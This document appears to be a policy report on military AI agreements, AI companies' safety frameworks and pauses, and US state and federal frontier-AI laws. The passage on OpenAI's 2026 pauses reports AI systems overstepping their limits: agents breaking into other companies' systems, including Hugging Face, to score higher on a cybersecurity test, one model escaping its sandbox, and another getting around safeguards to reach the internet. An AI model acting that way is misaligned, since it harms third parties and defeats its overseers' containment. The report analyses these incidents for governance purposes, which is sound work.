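Support for the declaration grew quickly at first. David Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries* reported 47 endorsements in November 2023, and Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) reported 54 by the following March. The endorsers included Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, which have advanced armed forces but are also American allies. China, Russia, India and Israel stayed out. The allies may therefore have joined more because of their ties to the United States than because of its experience with the technology.

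The campaign for a treaty has more supporters, though how many depends on what counts as support. In December 2025, 164 countries voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons. The resolution asked members of the CCW to finish drafting the elements of an agreement, "with a view to future negotiations", but did not demand a treaty. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) called an earlier vote on the same text a modest step. By November 2026 the campaign counted 98 countries that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted just over 70 that accepted the existing draft as a basis for negotiations.

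| Text | What it asks | Supporters | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Political Declaration** | Ten voluntary measures for military AI | 54 in March 2024 | Leads it | Has not endorsed it | Has not endorsed it |
| **2026 summit declaration** | 20 voluntary principles for military AI | 45 | Did not endorse it | Did not endorse it | Did not endorse it |
| **2025 UN resolution** | Finish the draft elements of an agreement on autonomous weapons | 164 | Voted against | Voted against | Abstained |
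| **Proposed treaty** | Bans on some autonomous weapons and binding limits on others | 98 in favour or open to it | Opposed starting negotiations | Opposed starting negotiations | Has favoured only a narrow ban |

The third row shows that a leading user can change sides within a year. The University of Padua Human Rights Centre's *United Nations* lists three opponents and 15 abstentions in the 2024 vote on autonomous weapons, and the United States was in neither group. In 2025 it voted against. On the same day, the General Assembly also demanded that humans keep control over nuclear command systems that use AI. Only nine countries opposed this, but they included six of the nine that have nuclear weapons. Three of the six, the United States, Britain and France, had already made similar commitments of their own, so they appear to have objected to the UN's text more than to the principle.

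Support for voluntary rules has weakened too. Governments have held three summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, a process separate from the American declaration. RSIS (2026) reports that more than 50 countries endorsed the first summit's statement in 2023 and more than 60 endorsed the second in 2024. Only 35 of the 85 countries at the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, signed its declaration, though the list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later reached 45. For the first time, neither the United States nor China supported the outcome.

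Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reports that tension between the United States and Europe made some governments hesitate. If so, the absence of one leading user may have kept others away. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, gave another reason, a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want limits but fear that adversaries will ignore them. He said Russia and China were moving very fast.

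The CCW's members made more progress in 2026 than in most of the previous decade. In September nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons (Geo News, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026). Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries then sought a binding agreement at the CCW's review conference in Geneva, but the United States, Russia and other military powers blocked the conference from authorising treaty negotiations (Jurist, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that the existing laws of war were enough.

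The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise. A group of government experts will draft an agreement in 2027 and 2028, and members will decide afterwards whether to make it binding. Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward. The ICRC (2026), the international Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty.

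Both sides have reason to think they gained something. The countries that want a treaty got the CCW to work on a text, even though the main users had objected to negotiating one. The users kept a veto over its content and legal force. If the drafting fails, supporters of a treaty could leave the CCW, as the landmine campaigners did. They would then probably face the same choice between a strict text and one that the countries most likely to use the weapons would join.

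### Does it matter who gives something up?

Nixon treated two kinds of weapon differently on the same day in 1969, which allows an unusual comparison. He gave up biological weapons completely, but kept the US stockpile of lethal chemical weapons and promised only not to use them first. The treaty on biological weapons opened for signature less than three years later, while the one banning chemical weapons did not open until 1993.

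This timing suggests that a capable country helps produce a treaty when it renounces a weapon. But armies also valued chemical weapons more than biological ones, which may explain both why Nixon kept them and why other governments took longer to agree to a ban. Countries tend to give up what they need least, and their rivals may find the same things easy to give up.

Rivals have rarely given up something they valued. The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after the American one ended, and European companies kept selling CFC sprays. France and Britain kept reprocessing nuclear fuel after the United States stopped. South Africa, which dismantled six nuclear bombs around 1990, is the only country that has given up nuclear weapons it built itself.

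A country that gives up a weapon it could use therefore seems to have somewhat more influence than countries that ban a weapon they never wanted, mainly because its decision makes a treaty easier to negotiate. The advantage is smaller than it first appears, because countries that did not depend on landmines produced a treaty that seems to have restrained even some non-members, while the American renunciation of biological weapons did not restrain the Soviet Union.

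The Montreal Protocol was the most effective of these agreements. Its members could measure production and trade in CFCs, refuse to trade with countries that stayed out, and pay poorer countries to switch, so the agreement did not rely on example. Making CFCs gave the United States some technical knowledge and an industry that wanted its rivals to face the same rules. But a government could impose a trade restriction without making CFCs, as long as other countries wanted to sell to its market.

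## Have safety-minded AI companies changed what their rivals do?

An AI company can't bind its rivals with a treaty or shut them out of a market, so it can change what they do only by example, by persuasion, or by attracting staff and customers they want. The best evidence that a company can influence its rivals this way is the spread of safety frameworks since 2023. Several rivals adopted frameworks like Anthropic's, though most waited for a deadline governments had arranged. They have been slower to match restraint that is more burdensome than publishing a document.

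### How safety frameworks spread

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic tied safeguards to capabilities, as GovAI notes, and promised to pause if it couldn't put those safeguards in place. Companies that wrote frameworks later mostly kept this structure but chose which risks to cover and set their own conditions for stopping.

| Company | First framework | What it shared with Anthropic's | What it changed or left out |
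|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | December 2023 | Levels of dangerous capability, with limits on deployment and further development | Added persuasion as a risk, then dropped it in 2025 |
| **Google DeepMind** | May 2024 | Capability thresholds tied to security and deployment measures | Could respond with extra protocols instead of a pause |
| **Naver** | Mid-2024 | Regular tests for misuse and loss of control | Sorted systems by purpose and need for safeguards, with no detailed capability levels |
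| **Meta** | February 2025 | Thresholds for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons, and a promise to stop development at the highest level of risk | Left out loss of control, and counted only dangers that its model would "uniquely" enable |
| **xAI** | Draft in February 2025, full version in August | Covered misuse and loss of control | Relied on benchmark scores, and accepted a model that lied in just under half the cases on a test of honesty |

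The nonprofit evaluator METR compared AI companies' safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that the three earliest all expressed an intention to explore outside or board oversight. Such an intention is much easier to copy than a duty to stop training.

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and METR reports that four more joined later. The signatories promised to define the level of severe risk they would not tolerate, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risk below that level. They also agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

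Twelve of the twenty signatories published frontier safety policies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had done so before the Seoul summit. Naver and Magic, a small start-up that builds coding models, followed later in 2024, and the other seven published around the Paris deadline. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which tracks these documents, lists six signatories with no published policy: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. The remaining two were IBM, which had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, whose framework covered AI that runs on its devices.

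### Did rivals copy Anthropic?

Anthropic credits its policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks "within a few months". OpenAI took three months, but Google DeepMind took eight and published its framework only four days before the Seoul summit opened. Both companies may have followed Anthropic's example, but they may also have been responding to pressure from governments, to advice from outside evaluators, or to the same risks as Anthropic.

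The companies' testing schedules offer some evidence that they borrowed from one another. Anthropic's first policy required new tests whenever a model's "effective compute" had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. Effective compute measures the scale of training, counting both computing power and more efficient methods. OpenAI chose to test at every doubling. Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning, and Naver planned to test every three months, or sooner if performance had grown sixfold. Four companies are unlikely to have invented such similar schedules independently. But the other three each changed Anthropic's numbers or measure, and Naver's schedule looks closer to Google DeepMind's than to Anthropic's.

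Companies could also have got the common structure from METR, which says it introduced the idea for these policies in 2023. METR, then part of another organisation, had already tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude. METR's *Published company policies* offers sample frameworks and invites AI companies to ask for help. METR's role weakens the case that Anthropic invented a practice that its rivals then copied. However, METR built no frontier models, so it could not show that a leading developer would accept such limits and stay in business. Anthropic could show this, which may have been its main contribution.

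The timing suggests that governments mattered most for the later adopters. Seven frameworks, including Meta's, appeared around one deadline in February 2025, and nothing Anthropic did that month explains why they arrived together. Governments were already involved in 2023, when Britain asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before the summit at Bletchley Park. OpenAI announced that October that it was writing what became its framework. Anthropic may still have influenced the later companies indirectly, because the Seoul commitments closely resemble the frameworks that already existed.

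If companies were mainly responding to risks in their own models, those with the most capable models should have published frameworks first. This fits OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but not Magic or Cohere, whose models were well behind the frontier. Shared risks better explain why so many frameworks cover biological weapons and cyberattacks, which evaluators already knew how to test for.

On the public evidence, Anthropic probably sped up the first few frameworks and gave governments a format, while the Seoul deadline did more to spread that format. Internal documents could settle how much Anthropic mattered. Its influence on OpenAI was small if OpenAI's drafts from before September 2023 already contained thresholds and conditions for stopping, and large if OpenAI's staff added them after reading Anthropic's policy. Statements by rivals would also be better evidence than Anthropic's account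 of its own success.

### Why a race to the top needs a legal minimum

Competition can reward a company for being safer without ensuring that every company is safe enough. Suppose five developers each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. If four of them cut their chance to 0.1% and the fifth changes nothing, the combined chance of a catastrophe falls from about 5% to about 1.4%. The fifth developer then accounts for roughly 70% of the remaining risk. Even if the other four eliminated their risk entirely, the total would fall by only 0.4 percentage points more.

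The pressure is also stronger for some problems than for others. Customers notice when a model invents facts or deletes their files, so rivals have to fix such faults quickly. But customers can't see whether a company has protected its models against theft by a foreign intelligence service. Job candidates know more, and Amodei says that rivals become interested in a responsible practice when candidates cite it as their reason for joining Anthropic. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz likes this mechanism but warns that candidates may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead rivals about what attracts staff.

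Mowshowitz's larger objection is that Anthropic's success draws rivals into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). He argues that this is a bad trade if even the best safety practices are inadequate. The objection depends on how much Anthropic has sped up the race towards superintelligence, which nobody has measured well.

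Supporters of the race to the top also want rules for everyone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) states that third parties would probably be best placed to judge the safety arguments of all relevant frontier developers. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. Some jurisdictions already require developers to publish frameworks, but a weak framework can meet such a requirement.

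### Does loosening spread too?

If AI companies influence their rivals' safeguards, they could weaken them as well as strengthen them. Anthropic's first policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly enough to risk catastrophe. In October 2024 it added a broader exception, under which it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic's models would then add little to the total risk. It promised that if it did this, it would publicly acknowledge the danger and press the US government to act.

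Two rivals soon had similar clauses. In February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. In April OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the danger had really changed and announce the adjustment, and it would still have to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Meta had no explicit exception, but its word "uniquely" could have much the same effect, because once a rival's model makes an attack possible, Meta's model no longer does so uniquely.

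Anthropic was again the first of the three to act. If publishing first suggests that it helped spread frameworks, acting first here suggests that it may have helped spread these exceptions too. The order of events proves neither, since all three companies faced the same competition and could have reached the same conclusion independently.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge, quoted by PC Gamer, to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outran its safety procedures. Anthropic argued that if careful companies stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It conceded that this situation had not yet arisen. One executive told TIME, in a remark quoted by Semafor, that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

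The revised policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic will keep its existing protections against misuse for biological weapons, for example, but it won't promise to meet the more ambitious recommendations alone. Its commitments to delay now depend on its competitors and apply to "highly capable" models, meaning models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or whose contribution to AI research plausibly doubles the pace of progress.

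| Situation | What Anthropic commits to do |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead over every competitor | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while the lead lasts |
| Every competitor with such a model can show strong safeguards | Match or exceed them, and delay as needed to do so |
| A competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could afford | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
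| The race is close and at least one competitor lacks strong safeguards | No commitment to delay, though Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing |

The last row matters most because it describes the most likely situation. Amodei himself writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so one careless rival is enough to release Anthropic from its commitment to delay, however careful the others are. The third row works in the opposite direction by making the race to the top a rule for Anthropic itself, but it applies only to improvements that burden Anthropic no more than they burden the competitor.

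According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the revision, thinks the earlier strategy of specific commitments was a mistake and prefers ambitious goals. Mowshowitz treats the change as a question of trust and asks how far Anthropic broke its promises. The answer also matters for influence, because a rival deciding whether to match a commitment has to judge whether the company that made it will keep it when that becomes hard.

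Competition doesn't explain every relaxation. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the maximum interval between comprehensive assessments from three months to six, saying the shorter interval had forced staff to test often instead of thoroughly. In May 2025 it decided that its next security standard need not protect against sophisticated insiders, and it activated that standard the same month. Anthropic said the threats in question didn't warrant such protection, but the change also made the standard easier to meet when it took effect.

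GovAI's fear that rivals would use the February revision as an excuse is harder to assess. The exceptions at OpenAI and Google DeepMind came about a year before the revision, so they can't be responses to it. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026) reports that OpenAI published a new framework in November 2026 for managing safety throughout a model's life. This suggests that OpenAI has not simply followed Anthropic towards fewer rules, though a longer framework is not necessarily stricter.

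### Anthropic's delay and its rivals' response

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each frontier model before using it in research meant to make later models more capable.

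By 5 December, no rival had publicly announced a matching delay. OpenAI responded by proposing a policy for the whole industry. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. 凤凰网's *AI巨头同日表态* (2026) notes that Altman did not propose a waiting period like Amodei's. It also cites a Financial Times report from the day before, in which Google DeepMind's new head partly attributed faster improvements and releases of its Gemini models to AI's growing role in AI research. Those comments do not suggest that Google is slowing down.

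OpenAI had already slowed down before Anthropic announced its delay. In July, its agents broke into the systems of other companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training. In August, Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported a pause in frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In September, OpenAI also delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around safeguards to reach the internet. Some of these pauses may overlap.

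Public calls for a slower race don't simply show OpenAI following Anthropic either. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a deliberate slowdown. On 11 September, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that Altman had discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals. Amodei published his first essay on pacing that weekend, and Altman and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX develops AI, welcomed it.

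Both companies were responding to the same events. Amodei said the Hugging Face breach was one of two developments that had convinced him to slow down, and he urged every frontier company to act as if it had happened to them. OpenAI therefore influenced Anthropic mainly through its failure, just as governments learn more from a serious accident than from years of safe operation. OpenAI's good practices may have mattered too. According to InfoQ, a footnote in Amodei's November essay mentions that OpenAI had been assessing the risks of internal training and deployment since the summer.

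In September, Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators the access that its employees have. Later that month, according to Amodei, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments for AI companies, recommended similar steps across the industry. This is a better case for Anthropic's influence, but the same summer incidents had also given the government its own reasons to want outside checks.

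### Can one company's pause persuade others?

Whether restraint can spread by example depends partly on what each company expects to gain by racing. Suppose two companies each get a payoff of 3 if both slow down and 2 if both race. If only one slows down, it gets 1 and its rival gets 4. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each company does better by racing whatever the other does. If one company pauses, its rival still has a reason to race, since it would get 4 by racing and only 3 by pausing too.

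Now suppose racing alone is so dangerous to the racer that it is worth only 2.5. A company still does better to race if its rival races, but it prefers to slow down if it is confident its rival will. An early pause can then help, especially if outsiders can verify it. The pauses at OpenAI suggest that executives see some danger to their own companies. But OpenAI acted after its own security failures, so the pauses don't show that it would slow down because Anthropic had.

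Rivals can't yet easily check how much progress Anthropic gave up by pausing pretraining. A reader of StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, asked whether the company might have just finished one round of pretraining and moved its computers to a later stage of training. According to 第一财经's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026), Anthropic did report that it was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects during the delay and had found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. In September, after Anthropic had made some earlier temporary changes of pace, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions.

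Rivals may also distrust a company's motive for urging restraint. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei proposed slowing it. A slowdown that preserves the leader's position benefits the leader, so its call for restraint is less persuasive than the same call from a company with no lead to protect. Anthropic's delay partly answers this objection because the company gave up time without any guarantee that others would do the same.

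The delay does little to slow AI progress. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic continues smaller-scale research in the meantime, and its rivals can keep training. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the group's response to Amodei's essay, called the essay a step in the right direction but argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably international coordination.

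The waiting period before using new models in research could have a larger effect, because it applies again each time a model advances the frontier. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, and that the 60-day wait Amodei wants as a legal minimum would delay it by 126 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. A 126-day delay is far short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk.

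Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. The comparison seems fair for the wait's direct effect. If the training delay gains only two or three days, its value depends mostly on the safety work Anthropic does in the meantime and on whether rivals follow. Anthropic has said that it will postpone training again if it hasn't met its own standard by January. A longer delay would be a greater sacrifice for Anthropic and would give Google and OpenAI a clearer choice between matching the delay and overtaking the company.

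## Have AI companies gained influence over the law by being at the frontier?

Since January 2026 California has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework, which several of them had already written voluntarily. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and most leading developers have signed a European code with much the same provisions. Frontier companies influenced all of these texts, because the drafters started from the companies' own practice. The companies have used their influence both to strengthen rules and to weaken them. So far, a large company seems able to stop a rule more easily than get one passed.

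### What Anthropic obtained in SB 1047

The first attempt to turn company frameworks into law failed. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047, a bill on models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, and the state could have sued them over an inadequate plan before any harm occurred. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, the bill also proposed a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and outside audits from 2028.

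In July Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly that it would not support the bill without substantial changes. It called the required plans "broadly similar in spirit" to frameworks that it and other developers had already adopted, so it objected mainly to enforcement. It argued that safety methods were changing too fast for a state agency to know which ones worked. Anthropic's leaders had spent months on its framework, but applying it to a product for the first time still revealed many ambiguities. Anthropic proposed instead that companies decide what to put in their plans and that the state mostly punish dishonesty about them. If a disaster happened, a poor plan would make the developer more likely to be liable.

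| Anthropic's request in July 2024 | The amended bill in August |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Yes, though an existing state agency took over some of its powers |
| Allow lawsuits before any harm only over missing or false plans, or an imminent catastrophe | Partly; the attorney general could still seek court orders to enforce the whole bill |
| Link liability for a disaster to the quality of the developer's plan | Yes |
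| Give developers 15 days to report a safety incident instead of 72 hours | No |
| Drop the duty on cloud companies to check who their large customers are | No |
| Protect fewer kinds of whistleblowing | No |

Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom in an August letter that the new version was halfway between the original bill and its own proposal. It thought the benefits now "likely outweigh" the costs, but it wasn't certain. Anthropic had clearly influenced the wording, mostly towards lighter enforcement. Newsom still vetoed the bill in September, objecting that it singled out models for their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings.

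Amodei described the episode in a December 2026 post on X, which 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026) reproduces in full in Chinese translation. For several weeks he spent hours a day on the bill, drafting alternative versions himself and discussing them with Wiener's team. He also tried to get other AI companies to soften their opposition, and thinks he almost succeeded, but they still found the amended bill too strict. He had concluded early on that a veto was almost certain unless at least one large AI company supported the bill or stayed neutral, and Anthropic was then too small to count.

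If Amodei is right, Anthropic's position at the frontier gave it access to the bill's author, but the outcome depended on larger companies that opposed the bill. Legislators gave up part of the bill without gaining the industry's consent. The House Science Committee Democrats (2024) were also an obstacle, telling the Assembly that "substantial problems" remained after the amendments.

### What survived in SB 53

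After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics and industry experts for advice. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, drew on their report, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, to report serious incidents to the state, and to protect whistleblowers. It doesn't specify which safeguards a framework must contain, and it gives the state no power to block a model.

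SB 53 closely matches most of what Anthropic had proposed in 2024. It gives developers 15 days to report most incidents, the period Anthropic had requested for SB 1047. That number may instead have come from the EU's AI Act, which already had a 15-day limit for serious incidents. However, California left out what Anthropic had called the core of its proposal, greater liability for a developer whose poor plan contributed to a disaster. Anthropic got the lighter duties it wanted, but this liability was supposed to make them effective.

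Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and contrasted it with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the earlier bill. But the bill's sponsors were three advocacy groups, none of which builds frontier models, according to a second analysis by the California Assembly. Several business associations opposed the bill or demanded changes. Late amendments let developers send the state confidential summaries of risk assessments for models they use internally, instead of making the assessments public. Legislators also dropped a planned requirement for outside audits.

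Amodei says that Anthropic had drafted a stronger version, which became one source for the bill, and that Wiener had to compromise until another large AI company was at least neutral. In August 2025, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a developer as complying with California's rules if it had signed the EU's code or a testing agreement with the federal government. The advocacy groups supplied the bill and Anthropic showed that a frontier developer could accept it, but companies that had not asked for the law seem to have limited how strict it could be.

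### How the first state influenced the next

New York's RAISE Act began as a stricter law than California's SB 53, whose example later helped to weaken it. The version that New York legislators passed in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53, prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Before signing it in December, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that replaced much of the text with language from SB 53. The changes removed the prohibition and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, but kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and added an oversight office.

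Illinois adopted a stricter version of the same model in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the law as based largely on those of California and New York. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) singles out its requirement for annual audits by an independent third party, which neither of the other states has. The audits begin in January 2028. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) explains that auditors will check whether a company follows its own published framework, so a company with an undemanding framework could still pass.

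The companies' preference for uniform rules helps explain the copying. Munis (2026) reported in April, in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, that the two companies were on opposite sides of a fight over liability for AI catastrophes. Both nevertheless supported SB 315, and OpenAI wanted other states to pass similar laws, according to PulseAugur's *Illinois passes landmark AI safety law, supported by OpenAI and Anthropic*. As in the California effect, a developer that already complies in one state gains if others adopt the same text. Davis Wright Tremaine argues in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the three laws now amount to a national standard in practice, because developers offer the same models across the country.

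The table separates what each text took from earlier ones and what its drafters changed.

| Text | Main source | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| **SB 1047**, vetoed in September 2024 | Companies' voluntary frameworks | Added outside audits and liability linked to the safety plan |
| **EU Code of Practice**, July 2025 | Companies' frameworks and the AI Act | Added outside evaluation of most new frontier models |
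| **SB 53**, September 2025 | SB 1047 and the working group's report | Left out audits and the liability rule |
| **RAISE Act**, December 2025 | SB 53, which replaced much of New York's own text | Shortened the deadline for reporting incidents |
| **SB 315**, July 2026 | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Brought back outside audits |

Companies had their clearest influence on the first two texts, which turned voluntary frameworks into formal rules. After that, states copied each other, though companies encouraged them to. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei credits Anthropic with helping to pass all three state laws, and he later claimed a key role in Illinois. He may be right that Anthropic helped win the votes, but the audit requirement, the main advance in the Illinois law, had appeared two years earlier in SB 1047. At that time, Anthropic worried that audits could distract from safety if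 the state handled them badly. Illinois also wrote the strictest of the three laws, although none of the leading frontier developers is based there.

### Who shaped the European code?

The EU's Code of Practice gives developers of general-purpose models a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Independent experts drafted its safety chapter after consulting about a thousand participants. They also held separate workshops for the companies that build the models, which gave those companies access that most advocacy groups lacked. Like the companies' own frameworks, the chapter requires a developer to define levels of risk, decide in advance which safeguards each level needs, and explain when it would hold a model back.

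The drafters also departed from the companies' frameworks. OpenAI removed persuasion from the main risks in its framework in April 2025, but the Code, published that July, lists harmful manipulation among the four risks every signatory must assess. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September. The timing doesn't prove that the Code caused this addition, but the evidence that it did is at least as good as the evidence that Anthropic's framework caused Google's first one.

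The Code also requires independent outside evaluators to test a model, unless the developer can't find anyone qualified or can show that the model is as safe as one already assessed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, although it still has to comply with the AI Act.

### What was in Anthropic's leaked federal bill?

The biggest remaining dispute is whether Congress should override the state laws (preemption). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that Congress is most likely to regulate when an industry fears a growing number of state rules more than a single federal one. Each state law therefore gives developers another reason to want a federal law, and to make sure they can accept it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's June 2026 proposal specified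 preemption in much more detail than how risk would be measured or which institutions would measure it.

Anthropic had taken a different public position. The Hill's *Anthropic CEO* reports that in 2025 Amodei called a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation "far too blunt an instrument". The Senate rejected the ban 99 to 1, though many state officials from both parties had also opposed it. Route Fifty's *California senator dings ‘ham handed’ approach to AI preemption* (2026) quotes Wiener as saying in February 2026 that it was "absurd" for Congress to block state rules without writing its own. Anthropic made much the same argument to Congress in June, according to *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026).

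That month Amodei also argued that transparency was no longer enough. He wanted compulsory testing by qualified third parties for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He also wanted the government to be able to block models that failed. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) notes that his proposal went further than President Trump's executive order on AI.

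On 16 October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to members of Congress. Critics compared it with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July. The table also includes Anthropic's public position from June. The last column is based on *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026).

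| Issue | Anthropic's public position in June | Leaked draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Evaluators** | A government agency, or private bodies that the government authorises and inspects | Private bodies that register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves | Evaluators need licences and have to meet standards |
| **Blocking a model** | The government can block it, with protection against political favouritism | The Commerce Department has to persuade a federal court | Easier than under the draft |
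| **State laws** | Congress should override them only with a rigorous federal law | Overrides laws on frontier AI, and stops states and their courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk | Overrides laws on frontier AI, but without the extra limit on suspending models |

*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the bill's conditions for blocking a model. The risk had to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve either more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. It also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The damage and casualty figures came from California's law, which used them to define the disasters companies should report on. The bill made them part of a federal test for blocking a model.

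### Did commercial interest prevail?

Hashim thought the draft seemed to put Anthropic's business interests ahead of its safety concerns. The draft let developers choose and pay their evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, predicted that without licensing, auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome checks. The draft also did not let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for a safe model, so making the rules stricter would have required another act of Congress.

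Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the groups that had sponsored SB 53, objected to the instructions for judges. The draft required courts to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public, but did not mention the harm from leaving the model available. If a model had a 1% chance of causing $500 billion in damage, the expected damage would be $5 billion, so blocking it would be worthwhile even if that cost developers and users $2 billion. But a judge who followed only the explicit instruction would count only the $2 billion. A 1% chance also might not have counted as an imminent risk.

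The FRONTIER Act's sponsors had also faced criticism over preemption. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called their Great American AI Act the best federal proposal so far, but thought its override of state laws would do more harm than the rest of the bill would do good. *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* replied that the override covered only the development of AI models, not the products companies build with them. Hashim also thought Anthropic's draft had better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research. A company interested only in avoiding costs would probably have left those provisions out.

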